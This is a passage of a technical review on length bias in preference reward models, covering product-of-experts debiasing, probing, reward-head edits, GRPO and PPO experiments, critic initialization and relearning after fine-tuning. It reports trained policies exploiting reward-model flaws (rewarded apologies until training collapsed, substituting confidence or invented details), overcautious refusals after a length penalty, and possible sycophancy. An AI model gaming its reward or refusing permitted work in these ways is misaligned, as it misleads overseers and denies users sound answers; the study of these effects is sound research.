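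They then edited only the score head. For each attribute, they computed C, the covariance between the representation and the attribute's coordinate, and subtracted a multiple λ of the head's component along C. At λ = 1, the new score has essentially zero covariance with that coordinate on the data used for the edit. With one attribute chosen for each dataset, the edit raised accuracy by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks designed to expose biases. Editing along the directions that their model used to reconstruct each attribute, instead of along C, raised accuracy by only about half a point. A method can therefore find a feature in the representation without finding the direction that matters for the score.

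Zero covariance means no correlation, so if better responses are also longer, a full correction would remove some of the reward for quality. Liu and colleagues limit this by choosing λ so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a set amount.

*ODIN* builds the same separation into training. Its length head and quality head share one representation, and an additional loss pushes the heads' weight vectors toward being orthogonal.

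### Why almost any reward model should encode length

A language model has to track word order, so information about position is present throughout the network. The score head takes as input the representation at the final token, whose position equals the combined length of the prompt and response. Attention can encode length even without an explicit position signal. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/n, so the contribution of a distinctive first token shrinks as the text grows. Longer responses also tend to contain more steps, examples and headings, so a probe could predict length from those features.

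Research on ordinary language models supports this expectation. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three frozen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted the length of a model's answer from its representation at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. On natural-language datasets, their average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, it was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the median guess. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of that improvement, so some of what the probe detects is the type of question.

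To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, Merzouk and colleagues added it to Llama's activations during generation. The answers became longer or shorter depending on the sign.

These probes predict how much text is still to come, but a reward model scores a finished response. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a more relevant quantity, fitting a regression from a model's hidden states to the number of tokens generated so far. A reward model built on such a backbone starts preference training with whatever length information the backbone has, and nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss directly removes it.

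We could therefore learn little from high probe accuracy on a product-of-experts reward model alone. Comparing the model with its pretrained backbone would show what preference training does to the feature, and comparing it with an ordinary reward model trained from the same backbone on the same data would show what debiasing adds. In Mendelson and Belinkov's classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning changed accessibility more than debiasing did, and a study without both comparisons would have confused the two effects.

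In *Probing Preference Representations*, the main probing benchmark for reward models, Wang, Huo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen reward models to predict six properties of a response, including whether human raters had judged it succinct or verbose. The benchmark does not compare these models with an untouched backbone, because its baselines had also been trained on preference data.

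The verbosity results are also hard to interpret. Probes on three reward models from different developers, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all had an accuracy of exactly 82.2%, and no model in the main results did better. The most likely explanation is that 82.2% of the test responses have the same label and these probes always predicted it. Wang and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass over about 14,700 examples in batches of 128, or roughly 115 updates at a low learning rate, which may not have been enough to learn more. Their labels also record how verbose a rater found the response, not its length in tokens. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence on whether reward models encode length, though its results for other properties may be sound.

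### How reward models differ from the classifiers

Several differences make it risky to assume that product-of-experts training would make length easier to extract, as it did with word overlap in BERT.

A reward model outputs a single number, so its last layer could in principle contain only that score. In the earlier worked example, annotators cared only about quality, and the main model learned 2q − 0.63l, where q shows which response is better and l shows which is longer. The network must compute length somewhere to produce this score, but the last layer need not keep length as a separate feature. If it keeps only the score, the four kinds of pair have reward differences of −2.63, −1.37, 1.37 and 2.63. A linear probe can split these values at only one point, so at best it identifies the longer response in 70% of pairs. It would be equally accurate on an ordinary reward model that learned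 2q. A nonlinear probe, however, could recover length perfectly from the debiased score.

The need to subtract length therefore favors computing it, but a linear probe won't necessarily find it more easily at the end. Real representations have thousands of dimensions and are unlikely to collapse to a single number. The same argument applies to a three-way classifier, but its output depends on two independent differences between logits, which leaves more room for a separate length feature.

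Reward models also differ from language inference classifiers because they are trained with a pairwise loss. A language inference classifier reads the premise and hypothesis together, and overlap is a relation between them. A reward model reads each response separately, and its loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Any length information common to both responses, such as that essay requests produce long answers, cancels in the loss. A probe trained on responses to many prompts could therefore predict length well by recognizing essay requests, even though this doesn't affect how the reward model compares two essays.

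These reward models are also much larger than BERT, often with billions of parameters. If a large pretrained backbone already makes length almost perfectly readable, debiasing can't make it much more readable. The only hint about the effect of size among the reward models tested so far is that the smallest Skywork model spread length over more directions than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork models did, but this is a single comparison between models with different backbones.

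Finally, length is continuous, unlike the presence of "not" in a hypothesis, so the difficulty of a length probe depends on how the researcher divides the lengths. Separating 171-word solutions from 477-word ones is so easy that the AUC reaches 1.000 and could not rise any further. Detecting a change would require a harder task, such as sorting responses into narrow length bands.

Data curation and products of experts may also affect representations differently. In Joshi and colleagues' classifiers, discarding examples to balance the labels barely changed how easily a probe could extract overlap, while a product of experts made overlap noticeably easier to extract. Results from reward models trained on curated data could therefore understate the effect of product-of-experts training on representations.

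### The missing experiment

A direct test would start several reward models from the same pretrained backbone and train them on the same preference pairs:

1. an ordinary reward model
2. a product of experts with a frozen bias-only model that sees only the lengths of the two responses
3. a product of experts trained jointly with a small, noisy model, as Shen and colleagues did
4. a product of experts whose bias-only model sees an unrelated feature, such as whether a response contains a list

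The second model gives the cleanest test because its bias-only model cannot learn anything except length and what length predicts. The third would show whether the result holds for the published method. The fourth would show whether any change comes from subtracting length in particular or from product-of-experts training in general.

Researchers would then freeze all four models and probe them, along with the pretrained backbone and a copy with random weights. Each prompt in the probing set should have many responses, labeled by whether they are longer than the median for that prompt, so that the prompt alone doesn't predict the label. Compression would be a better measure than accuracy. The probes should also test a few unrelated properties, since debiasing made many features in BERT slightly more accessible. A nonlinear probe would detect length information that the last layer has incorporated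 into the score.

Each method needs several training runs. In Mendelson and Belinkov's results for overlap on MNLI, ordinary models had a compression of 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds. With the same standard deviation and five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be about 0.13. An increase of 12%, the smallest they found for that feature, would be about three standard errors and fairly easy to detect. An increase of 3% would be less than one standard error and indistinguishable from noise.

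Researchers could also test why the change occurs by generating the preference labels themselves, using math solutions whose correctness they can check. Suppose that correct solutions tend to be longer but the labels depend only on correctness. An ordinary reward model then doesn't have to use length to predict the labels, while the main model in a product of experts has to subtract it, so compression should be higher for the main model. If the researchers add a suitable bonus for length to the labels, the prediction reverses, because the ordinary model now has to use length and the main model doesn't. If compression were higher for the main model in both cases, the need to subtract length could not be the whole explanation.

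To measure whether the score uses length, the researchers would rewrite responses at different lengths while keeping their content as constant as possible, compute the average direction in which the representations change, and compare it with the score head. If length became easier to extract while the head stayed at right angles to that direction, the classifier result would have carried over, but the score would have no linear length bias for those responses. If the head had weight along the direction, the sign of that weight would show whether the main model still rewarded length or had learned to penalize it.

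## What happens when a policy is optimized against such a reward model?

In ordinary training, the policy receives only the reward model's score. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual setup, with one scalar reward per response.

For length information in the representation to affect the policy, it has to reach that score or enter training by another route.

### Inert, canceled and dormant features

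Suppose a probe extracts length easily from a reward model's last layer. That result fits at least three situations, which lead to different policies.

If the length information is inert, the score head gives length no weight, and no earlier layer has mixed length into the features the head uses. The policy then gains no reward by changing the length of a response at fixed quality.

In the **canceled** case, the head uses length, but on the audit data length's effect on the score offsets that of a correlated feature, such as quality. The score then looks unrelated to length only because of how the two features are distributed in that dataset. In the earlier toy model, by contrast, subtracting length from a coordinate equal to quality plus length was harmless because it removed length for every response.

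A length bias can be **dormant**, meaning that length affects the score only for responses unlike the training data. For example, one coordinate of the representation could be zero for every response of up to 500 tokens and then rise by 1 for each additional 100 tokens. If no training response exceeds 500 tokens, this coordinate is zero for both responses in every training pair. The gradient for the head's weight on it is then always zero, so the weight stays near its random starting value. Say that value is 0.3, and the rest of the score is 2 for a good response and −2 for a poor one. A poor response of 2,000 tokens then scores −2 + 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, while a good response of up to 500 tokens scores 2.

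A probe trained on the audit data could find length equally well whether the feature is inert, canceled or dormant, because the probe doesn't use the reward head. Comparing the head with the direction in which matched rewrites move the representation can distinguish an inert feature from a canceled one. This comparison would miss a dormant feature unless the rewrites include responses as unusual as the ones the policy will eventually write.

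Optimization can make such responses more common, a problem that *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls policy-induced distribution shift.

Lamparth and colleagues cite a possible example from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a reward, computed from how much more likely it makes a response than the starting policy did. Park and colleagues (2024) found that this implied reward correlated only weakly with response length on the training preferences but substantially on the policy's own responses. Even with a length penalty in training, length explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implied reward on the policy's responses in 11 of 12 settings. These figures could reflect a dormant feature, a canceled feature, or both.

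### A score with zero correlation that favors short answers

We can apply the earlier worked example, in which quality and length agree 70% of the time, to single responses instead of pairs to show how a canceled feature affects a policy. Let q be +1 for a good response and −1 for a poor one, and let l be +1 for a long response and −1 for a short one. Half of the audit responses are good and half are long.

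In that example, a product of experts with a frozen bias-only model learned 2q − 0.63l, which has a correlation of 0.09 with length. A developer who tuned the penalty until the correlation was zero would get 2q − 0.8l. Its covariance with length is 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, where 0.4 is the average of q times l.

The second-to-last column below shows what a policy writes after optimization against this score, and the last column shows the same for a score that depends only on quality. In both, the starting policy is assumed to have the same mix of responses as the audit set, and β, which controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point, is set to 1.

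| Response | Share of audit set | Score 2q − 0.8l | Share after optimizing 2q − 0.8l | Share after optimizing 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long | 35% | 1.2 | 31.0% | 68.7% |
| Good, short | 15% | 2.8 | 65.9% | 29.5% |
| Poor, long | 15% | −2.8 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Poor, short | 35% | −1.2 | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The reward model scores a short response 1.6 points higher than a long one of the same quality, even though long and short responses both average zero on the audit set. The policy therefore learns to write short responses, and the share of long ones falls from 50% to 31%. Optimizing for quality alone would have raised that share to 69%, because good responses in this example are usually long.

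The correlation between score and length depends on how often quality and length agree:

| How often q and l agree | Correlation of 2q − 0.8l with length |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.37 |
| 30% | −0.66 |

If the policy makes quality and length independent, the correlation between score and length is −0.37. In the optimized policy above, it is −0.70, because almost all of the responses are good and length accounts for most of the remaining variation in score. For the product-of-experts score, 2q − 0.63l, the correlation would fall from 0.09 to −0.30 if quality and length became independent.

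A regression of the score on both q and l would return a length coefficient of −0.8 in every row of the table. The correlation hides this penalty because it does not control for quality. But the developer usually cannot measure quality, except on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems.

The toy policy loses little by following the wrong score, since 96.9% of its responses are good compared with 98.2% under the quality-only score. Shortening a response does no harm in this example if its quality stays the same, and the harm in practice would come from other changes that occur when answers get shorter.

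Some training algorithms can amplify even a tiny length penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation within the group. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this division as what distinguishes GRPO from related methods. Suppose all four responses in a group are good and two are long. With the score 2q − 0.05l, the long ones receive 1.95 and the short ones 2.05. After normalization, these become −1 and +1, the same as with a penalty of 0.8. A small leftover bias can therefore provide the whole training signal once the responses to a prompt are equally good. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the normalization.

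### What audit data cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues study this problem for any correction that targets a single bias. They measure reliance with the regression coefficient described earlier, which depends on the dataset. A correction that sets the coefficient to zero on the audit distribution may therefore leave it nonzero on the policy's responses. The coefficient can stay the same if the score is exactly linear in the listed features, as in the toy example, but the scores of real reward models are not.

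They compare the policies trained before and after a correction, and classify the correction by whether the true reward rises and whether the policy's average on any other spurious feature changes.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

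Their main theorem is that no measurement on the audit distribution can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit response.

The proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the reward model's score is the sum of all three. The features are independent in the audit data, so the correction subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality. The proof then applies the same correction to four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features.

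For a linear score and normally distributed features, removing length from the score lowers the optimized policy's average on each other feature by that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. The four policies therefore end up in different places:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
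| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5/β | Slightly negative | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The auditor gets identical data in all four rows, because the starting policy plays no part in the audit.

The definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious feature, even when the policy does not exploit that feature more in place of length. In the third row, for example, confidence falls after the correction. If the correlation between length and confidence had the opposite sign, confidence would rise instead, and the proof would still work.

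The theorem also depends on the audit data coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that an auditor who samples from the starting policy and knows β can estimate what the optimized policy will do by weighting each sample by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

Audits can still be informative in practice, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and used other reward models to stand in for the true reward. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses, and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. These correlations suggest that a fixed benchmark is a useful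 but imperfect predictor.

According to a companion theorem, measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on both optimized policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is true almost by definition, since those measurements define the categories. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to report.

The analysis applies naturally to a product of experts whose bias-only model is frozen and sees only length, because training then amounts to subtracting a length term, as the theorem's corrections do. Joint training may not have this effect.

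Subtracting a term can also change the spread of the scores, which ranking accuracy does not measure. Halving every score leaves all rankings intact but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. In the earlier example where annotators followed 2q + l, the standard deviation was 2.57 for the ordinary score and 1.97 for the main model's debiased score. At the same β, the debiased score would keep the policy closer to its starting point, which alone could limit how much its replies lengthen. Shen and colleagues normalized and clipped their rewards during PPO, so a difference in scale probably explains little of the reduced lengthening in their experiment.

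### A length penalty during training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value and 600 steps per run.

They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions with free-form answers (TriviaQA). For each trivia question, the policy also output a confidence level. The AUC in the table is the probability that a correct answer had a higher confidence level than an incorrect one.

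| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens. Multiple-choice accuracy did not drop, but trivia accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes, not reinforcement learning in general.

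Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as substitution. Earlier studies had found that reward models score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and hedging takes extra words. A length penalty removes the hedges, which the reward model already penalized. An independent audit found other features of the same reward model that a policy could exploit. The model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a language-model judge rated unfavorably, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

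The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Sounding slightly more certain does not make an answer wrong, so something else in the policy must have changed. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policy refused more questions. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

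Without the penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, so the penalty was not correcting a strong bias either. The experiment shows what can happen when a developer pushes a policy toward shorter answers, as an overcorrected product-of-experts reward also would.

The reward model stayed frozen in all twelve runs, and the penalty was calculated outside it. The penalty therefore changed the score of a given response but not the model's representation of it, which was the same whether or not the policy became less accurate.

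In another experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Miao and colleagues (2025) used PPO with the same type of penalty on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. The evidence for this shift toward refusals was qualitative, and Miao and colleagues did not compare refusals with those of an unpenalized policy.

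Shorter answers could also be more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts about disputes in which Reddit users had judged the poster at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and post. Penalizing length might therefore favor endorsement, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

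### Two corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. The first, from Fein and colleagues, projects a length direction out of the representation. The second, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the score.

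For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with responses pooled across prompts. But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the first three numeric columns below give the average correlation within prompts. The last two give length-controlled win rates of the responses picked after each correction against those picked without it, where 50% means no change.

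| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, direction removed | Correlation, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
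| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

After the curve was subtracted, all four newer models favored shorter responses within a prompt, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, the same method made all four favor longer responses, more strongly than any length preference they had before. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the share of selected math answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

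Differences between prompts could explain why the direction varied. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive higher scores, the fitted curve rises with length even when length makes no difference among responses to the same prompt, and subtracting the curve penalizes longer responses. On math problems, longer solutions may instead belong to harder problems with lower scores, so subtracting the curve would favor longer solutions.

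A product of experts should avoid this error, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in its pairwise loss. But a developer could still misjudge the result by checking it with a correlation pooled across prompts.

Even the within-prompt correlation predicted the outcome poorly. Removing the length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B brought its correlation close to zero but produced the lowest win rate in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest remaining correlation after the curve was subtracted, yet its win rate improved. Most of these changes are small, and the length-controlled win rate does not fully remove the influence of length. Still, the results are evidence against treating zero correlation as the goal.

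None of these experiments used a product-of-experts reward model. The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that responses lengthened less and had higher win rates. The survey by Lamparth and colleagues, mentioned earlier, places this result among 12 of 30 corrections that improved the policy by some measure but are not certified as successes. Five others lowered the true reward in at least one setting, and the remaining 13 could not be classified. For every method in the survey, too little was reported to rule out that the policy had started to exploit some other feature.

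### The critic as a second route

PPO usually trains a critic, also called a value model, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the final reward from an unfinished response, and PPO uses these estimates to assign credit to individual tokens. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. The copy inherits the reward model's representation, so length information could influence training even if it didn't affect the reward model's score.

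Several sources describe this as normal practice, though none counts how many developers follow it:

- *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) calls it a common setting.
- *Efficient RLHF* (2023) includes it in its description of the standard method.
- *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) does the same in its replication of earlier work by OpenAI on summarization.
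- *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) lists it as one of two common practices.
- *GRPO-λ* (2025) describes critics as often starting from a reward model.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes initializing the critic from the reward model without its linear head, then training the critic for 50 iterations before updating the policy. If the reward model had been trained with product-of-experts debiasing, the critic would have kept its representation but not the head that had learned to ignore or offset length. The critic's new head could then use length wherever it helped predict the reward.

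Whether this would bias the policy depends on how PPO uses the critic. Let V_t be the critic's estimate after t tokens and R the final reward. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, PPO measures how much better than expected each step turned out:

- δ_t = V_(t+1) − V_t before the last token
- δ_t = R − V_t at the last token

The advantage determines how strongly PPO reinforces a token. It equals δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, where λ is now a PPO setting between 0 and 1.

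If λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is R − V_t. The critic then serves only as a baseline. It produces V_t before the policy chooses the next token, so subtracting V_t does not change the average update, even if V_t depends heavily on length. A poor estimate makes training noisier but does not by itself reward long or short answers.

If λ is below 1, the critic's later estimates no longer cancel. The final reward reaches a token 200 steps earlier with a weight of λ²⁰⁰, which is 0.13 for λ = 0.99 and 0.00004 for λ = 0.95. Most of the signal for early tokens then comes from the critic. If its estimates wrongly rise with length, PPO will reinforce tokens that make the response longer.

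A related error occurs in practice when a critic is initialized from a reward model. *VAPO* (2025) explains that the reward model, trained to score finished responses, tends to give incomplete ones lower scores. The critic carries this error into the advantages, where it accumulates over long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, naively applying PPO to long reasoning tasks made output length collapse and accuracy fall with it, so the critic's initialization can affect response length. But an ordinary reward model would cause this error too, because it comes from scoring unfinished text.

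Such an effect may fade as the critic learns to predict the rewards that the policy actually receives. In the InternLM2 experiment, a critic copied from the reward model had larger errors at first than one copied from the starting policy, but smaller errors after about 20 iterations. In *Secrets of RLHF*, copying the critic from either model led to similar results. Neither experiment used a product-of-experts reward model or measured leftover length bias.

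Many current training runs have no such critic. GRPO replaces it with the average reward of the group, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for reasoning models. But *AMIR-GRPO* still calls PPO the standard choice, and *T1* (2026) uses PPO to train agents that work in a computer terminal. The critic in *T1* is a full-size model trained beforehand on the agent's own attempts at tasks, with λ = 1, so a preference reward model's representation does not enter training through the critic.

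A critic would matter much more if its output became the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this for mathematical reasoning by freezing a trained critic and using it to reward a new policy. That critic learned from math training, not from a preference reward model. If a developer instead built a critic from a product-of-experts reward model and its new head used length, length would become part of the policy's objective.

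### Is the hidden feature harmless?

The best argument that length information left in the representation is harmless is that a feature that doesn't affect the reward cannot change which policy is best, and without a critic, it has no other obvious way to influence the policy. A reward model may also need information about length to judge whether an answer is complete or unnecessarily wordy. In the GRPO experiment, accuracy fell even though the reward model's representation did not change, so erasing length from that representation would not have removed the cause.

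The concern is that product-of-experts training does not ensure that the feature has no effect on the reward and, as in the worked example, can lead the main model to penalize length. The size of the penalty depends on how quality and length are related in the training data, and optimizing the policy can change that relation. A small error in the head may go unnoticed on audit data, yet once most of the policy's responses are good, it may dominate the differences in reward between them.

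A policy can also exploit a simple feature until training fails. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologizing to raise its reward, and training collapsed. That reward model was not a product of experts, and apologies directly affected its score.

Encoding length makes a length-dependent score possible, but it is only weak evidence of a problem because most reward models probably encode length. A score that depends on length for the policy's own responses is much stronger evidence, and a developer can test for it without training a policy. The developer could use the main model to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt, rewrite the selected responses at several lengths, and measure how the score changes. They could also compare the selected responses with those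 an ordinary reward model picks, to see whether confidence, sycophancy or accuracy had shifted. If they retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training, they would need to repeat the test, because the head could learn to use length differently.

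## Could fine-tuning bring the shortcut back?

Developers can keep training a reward model after its first release. They can collect preferences on new kinds of responses as the policy starts to write them, adapt a general reward model to a field such as medicine, or use it to initialize another model, as with the critics in the previous section. By then they have usually discarded the bias-only model, so if annotators still tend to pick longer answers, the main model could learn the shortcut after all.

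The risk depends partly on which weights change. In head retraining, the developer freezes the representation and fits a new final layer. For preference pairs, fitting this layer is a logistic regression on the difference between two representations, h_a − h_b. With enough data and training steps, the new layer does not depend on the old head, so any debiasing in the old head is lost.

Full fine-tuning changes the backbone too. The backbone takes the whole response as input, so it can learn to compute length again even if earlier training erased length from the last layer. But full fine-tuning often starts from the old head and stops early, so it may preserve some of the debiasing.

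### Retraining the final layer of debiased classifiers

The closest direct test comes from Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They debiased text classifiers for gender by changing the training data, not by using a product of experts.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with about 120 million parameters, to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. The original data are unbalanced: only 15% of the software engineers, for example, are women. Orgad and colleagues tried three corrections:

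- scrubbing, which removes first names and gendered words such as "she" and "husband"
- subsampling, which discards biographies until each occupation has as many women as men
- oversampling, which repeats biographies to reach the same balance

They probed each model's representation for gender, froze it, and trained a new final layer on the original data.

The table gives two of their bias measures. For the first, they took the share of women in each occupation whom the model classified correctly, subtracted the share for men, and correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. A high correlation means the model recognizes women better, relative to men, in occupations where women are more common. The second, the sufficiency gap, compares the true occupations of women and men who received the same prediction. Each arrow points from the value before head retraining to the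 value after it.

| Training data | Compression for gender | Correlation | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 9.5 → 9.7 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 8.3 → 10.9 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.2 → 8.4 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 4.9 → 5.2 |

Subsampling had reduced both measures the most, but retraining the head reversed about 87% of each reduction. Gender was still about as easy to extract from the subsampled models as from the ordinary ones (the difference in compression was not statistically significant). The subsampling result is probably the most relevant to a product of experts, because balancing the data and subtracting a well-fitted bias-only model train a classifier toward the same target at their optimum.

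The scrubbed models had the lowest compression and regained the least bias. Scrubbing had only lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.70, so they had little to regain on that measure. The sufficiency gap is better evidence, since scrubbing had roughly halved it and it stayed low after retraining. A developer could not use this method for length, though, because length can't be deleted from a response the way "she" can be deleted from a biography, leaving the rest intact.

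Orgad and colleagues also trained a final layer on a RoBERTa model that they had not fine-tuned. The correlation was 0.84 with the original data but only 0.16 with subsampled data, although gender was very easy to extract from the representation (a compression of 10.1). The representation was identical in both cases, so the final layer accounted for the whole difference.

Head retraining can therefore also reduce a bias, if the data or the loss discourages it. For example, *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) freezes an image classifier's features, looks for directions that lead the classifier to give the same label to examples of different classes, and retrains the last layer so that those directions no longer predict the label.

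Compression only moderately predicted which biases returned in the occupation models. After retraining, it explained 30% of the variation in the first measure and 57% of the variation in the sufficiency gap, up from 5% and 20%. But for the gap in false-positive rates, the figure fell from 35% to 5%, and the subsampled models ended up with the largest gap. These percentages come from repeated runs of only four kinds of training, so they rest on less independent evidence than the number of runs suggests.

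### Pronouns, and a conflict with the earlier probing results

The second task was coreference resolution, in which a model links expressions that refer to the same person. Orgad and colleagues tested it on sentences with two occupations and one pronoun, such as one in which a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" is busy. They measured how much better the model did when the correct answer matched a gender stereotype. The two corrections were anonymization, which removed named entities from the training data, and counterfactual augmentation, which added copies of the examples with male entities replaced by female ones.

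| Training data | Compression for gender | Advantage on stereotypical sentences, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Anonymized | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Augmented | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Augmentation lowered both compression and bias. Retraining the head reversed about a third of the reduction in bias in models with augmentation alone, and about a tenth in models with both corrections. Compression explained 71% of the variation in bias after retraining, but it was less useful for telling similar models apart. Models with both corrections had slightly higher compression than models with augmentation alone, but regained less bias.

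These results differ from those of Mendelson and Belinkov, who found that debiasing generally made the bias feature easier to extract. Orgad and colleagues point out that the earlier study concerned non-social biases, which arise from accidental correlations in a dataset. In their own experiments, some corrections raised compression and others lowered it. They leave the reason for the difference to future work.

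Whether the task needs the feature may be part of the reason. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered compression for gender from 10.1 to 4.1 in the occupation task but raised it from 0.96 to 1.98 in the coreference task. Guessing someone's gender helps to resolve a pronoun, but a biography usually reveals a person's occupation without that guess. This fits Joshi and colleagues' argument that features needed for the task stay easy to extract. The methods also differ, since scrubbing and augmentation change the text the model reads, while a product of experts changes only how strongly each example affects training.

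### Why easier extraction should speed up relearning

A new score head is much like a linear probe, except that it learns to predict preferences instead of length. If a probe can learn to predict length from few examples, a new head should also learn to use length quickly when length helps predict preferences.

In a toy model, suppose one coordinate of the representation is κl, where l is length and κ sets how strongly the representation expresses it. The head gives this coordinate a weight u, so the length term in the score is κul. A step of gradient descent changes u in proportion to κ, so it changes the length term in proportion to κ². If debiasing doubled κ, the head would initially relearn length four times as fast. With unlimited training, it would reach the same length term for any κ above zero. Extractability should therefore affect how much data and training it takes for the shortcut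 to return more than it affects the shortcut's final strength.

The model can also learn the feature the developer wants it to use, so it matters how easy the shortcut is to learn compared with that feature. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* by fine-tuning language models to recognize grammatical sentences. In each training set, a true grammatical feature always predicted the label, and a spurious feature, such as sentence length, usually accompanied it. They then added counterexamples, in which the spurious feature appeared without the true one, and measured what share of the data had to be counterexamples before the model ignored the spurious feature.

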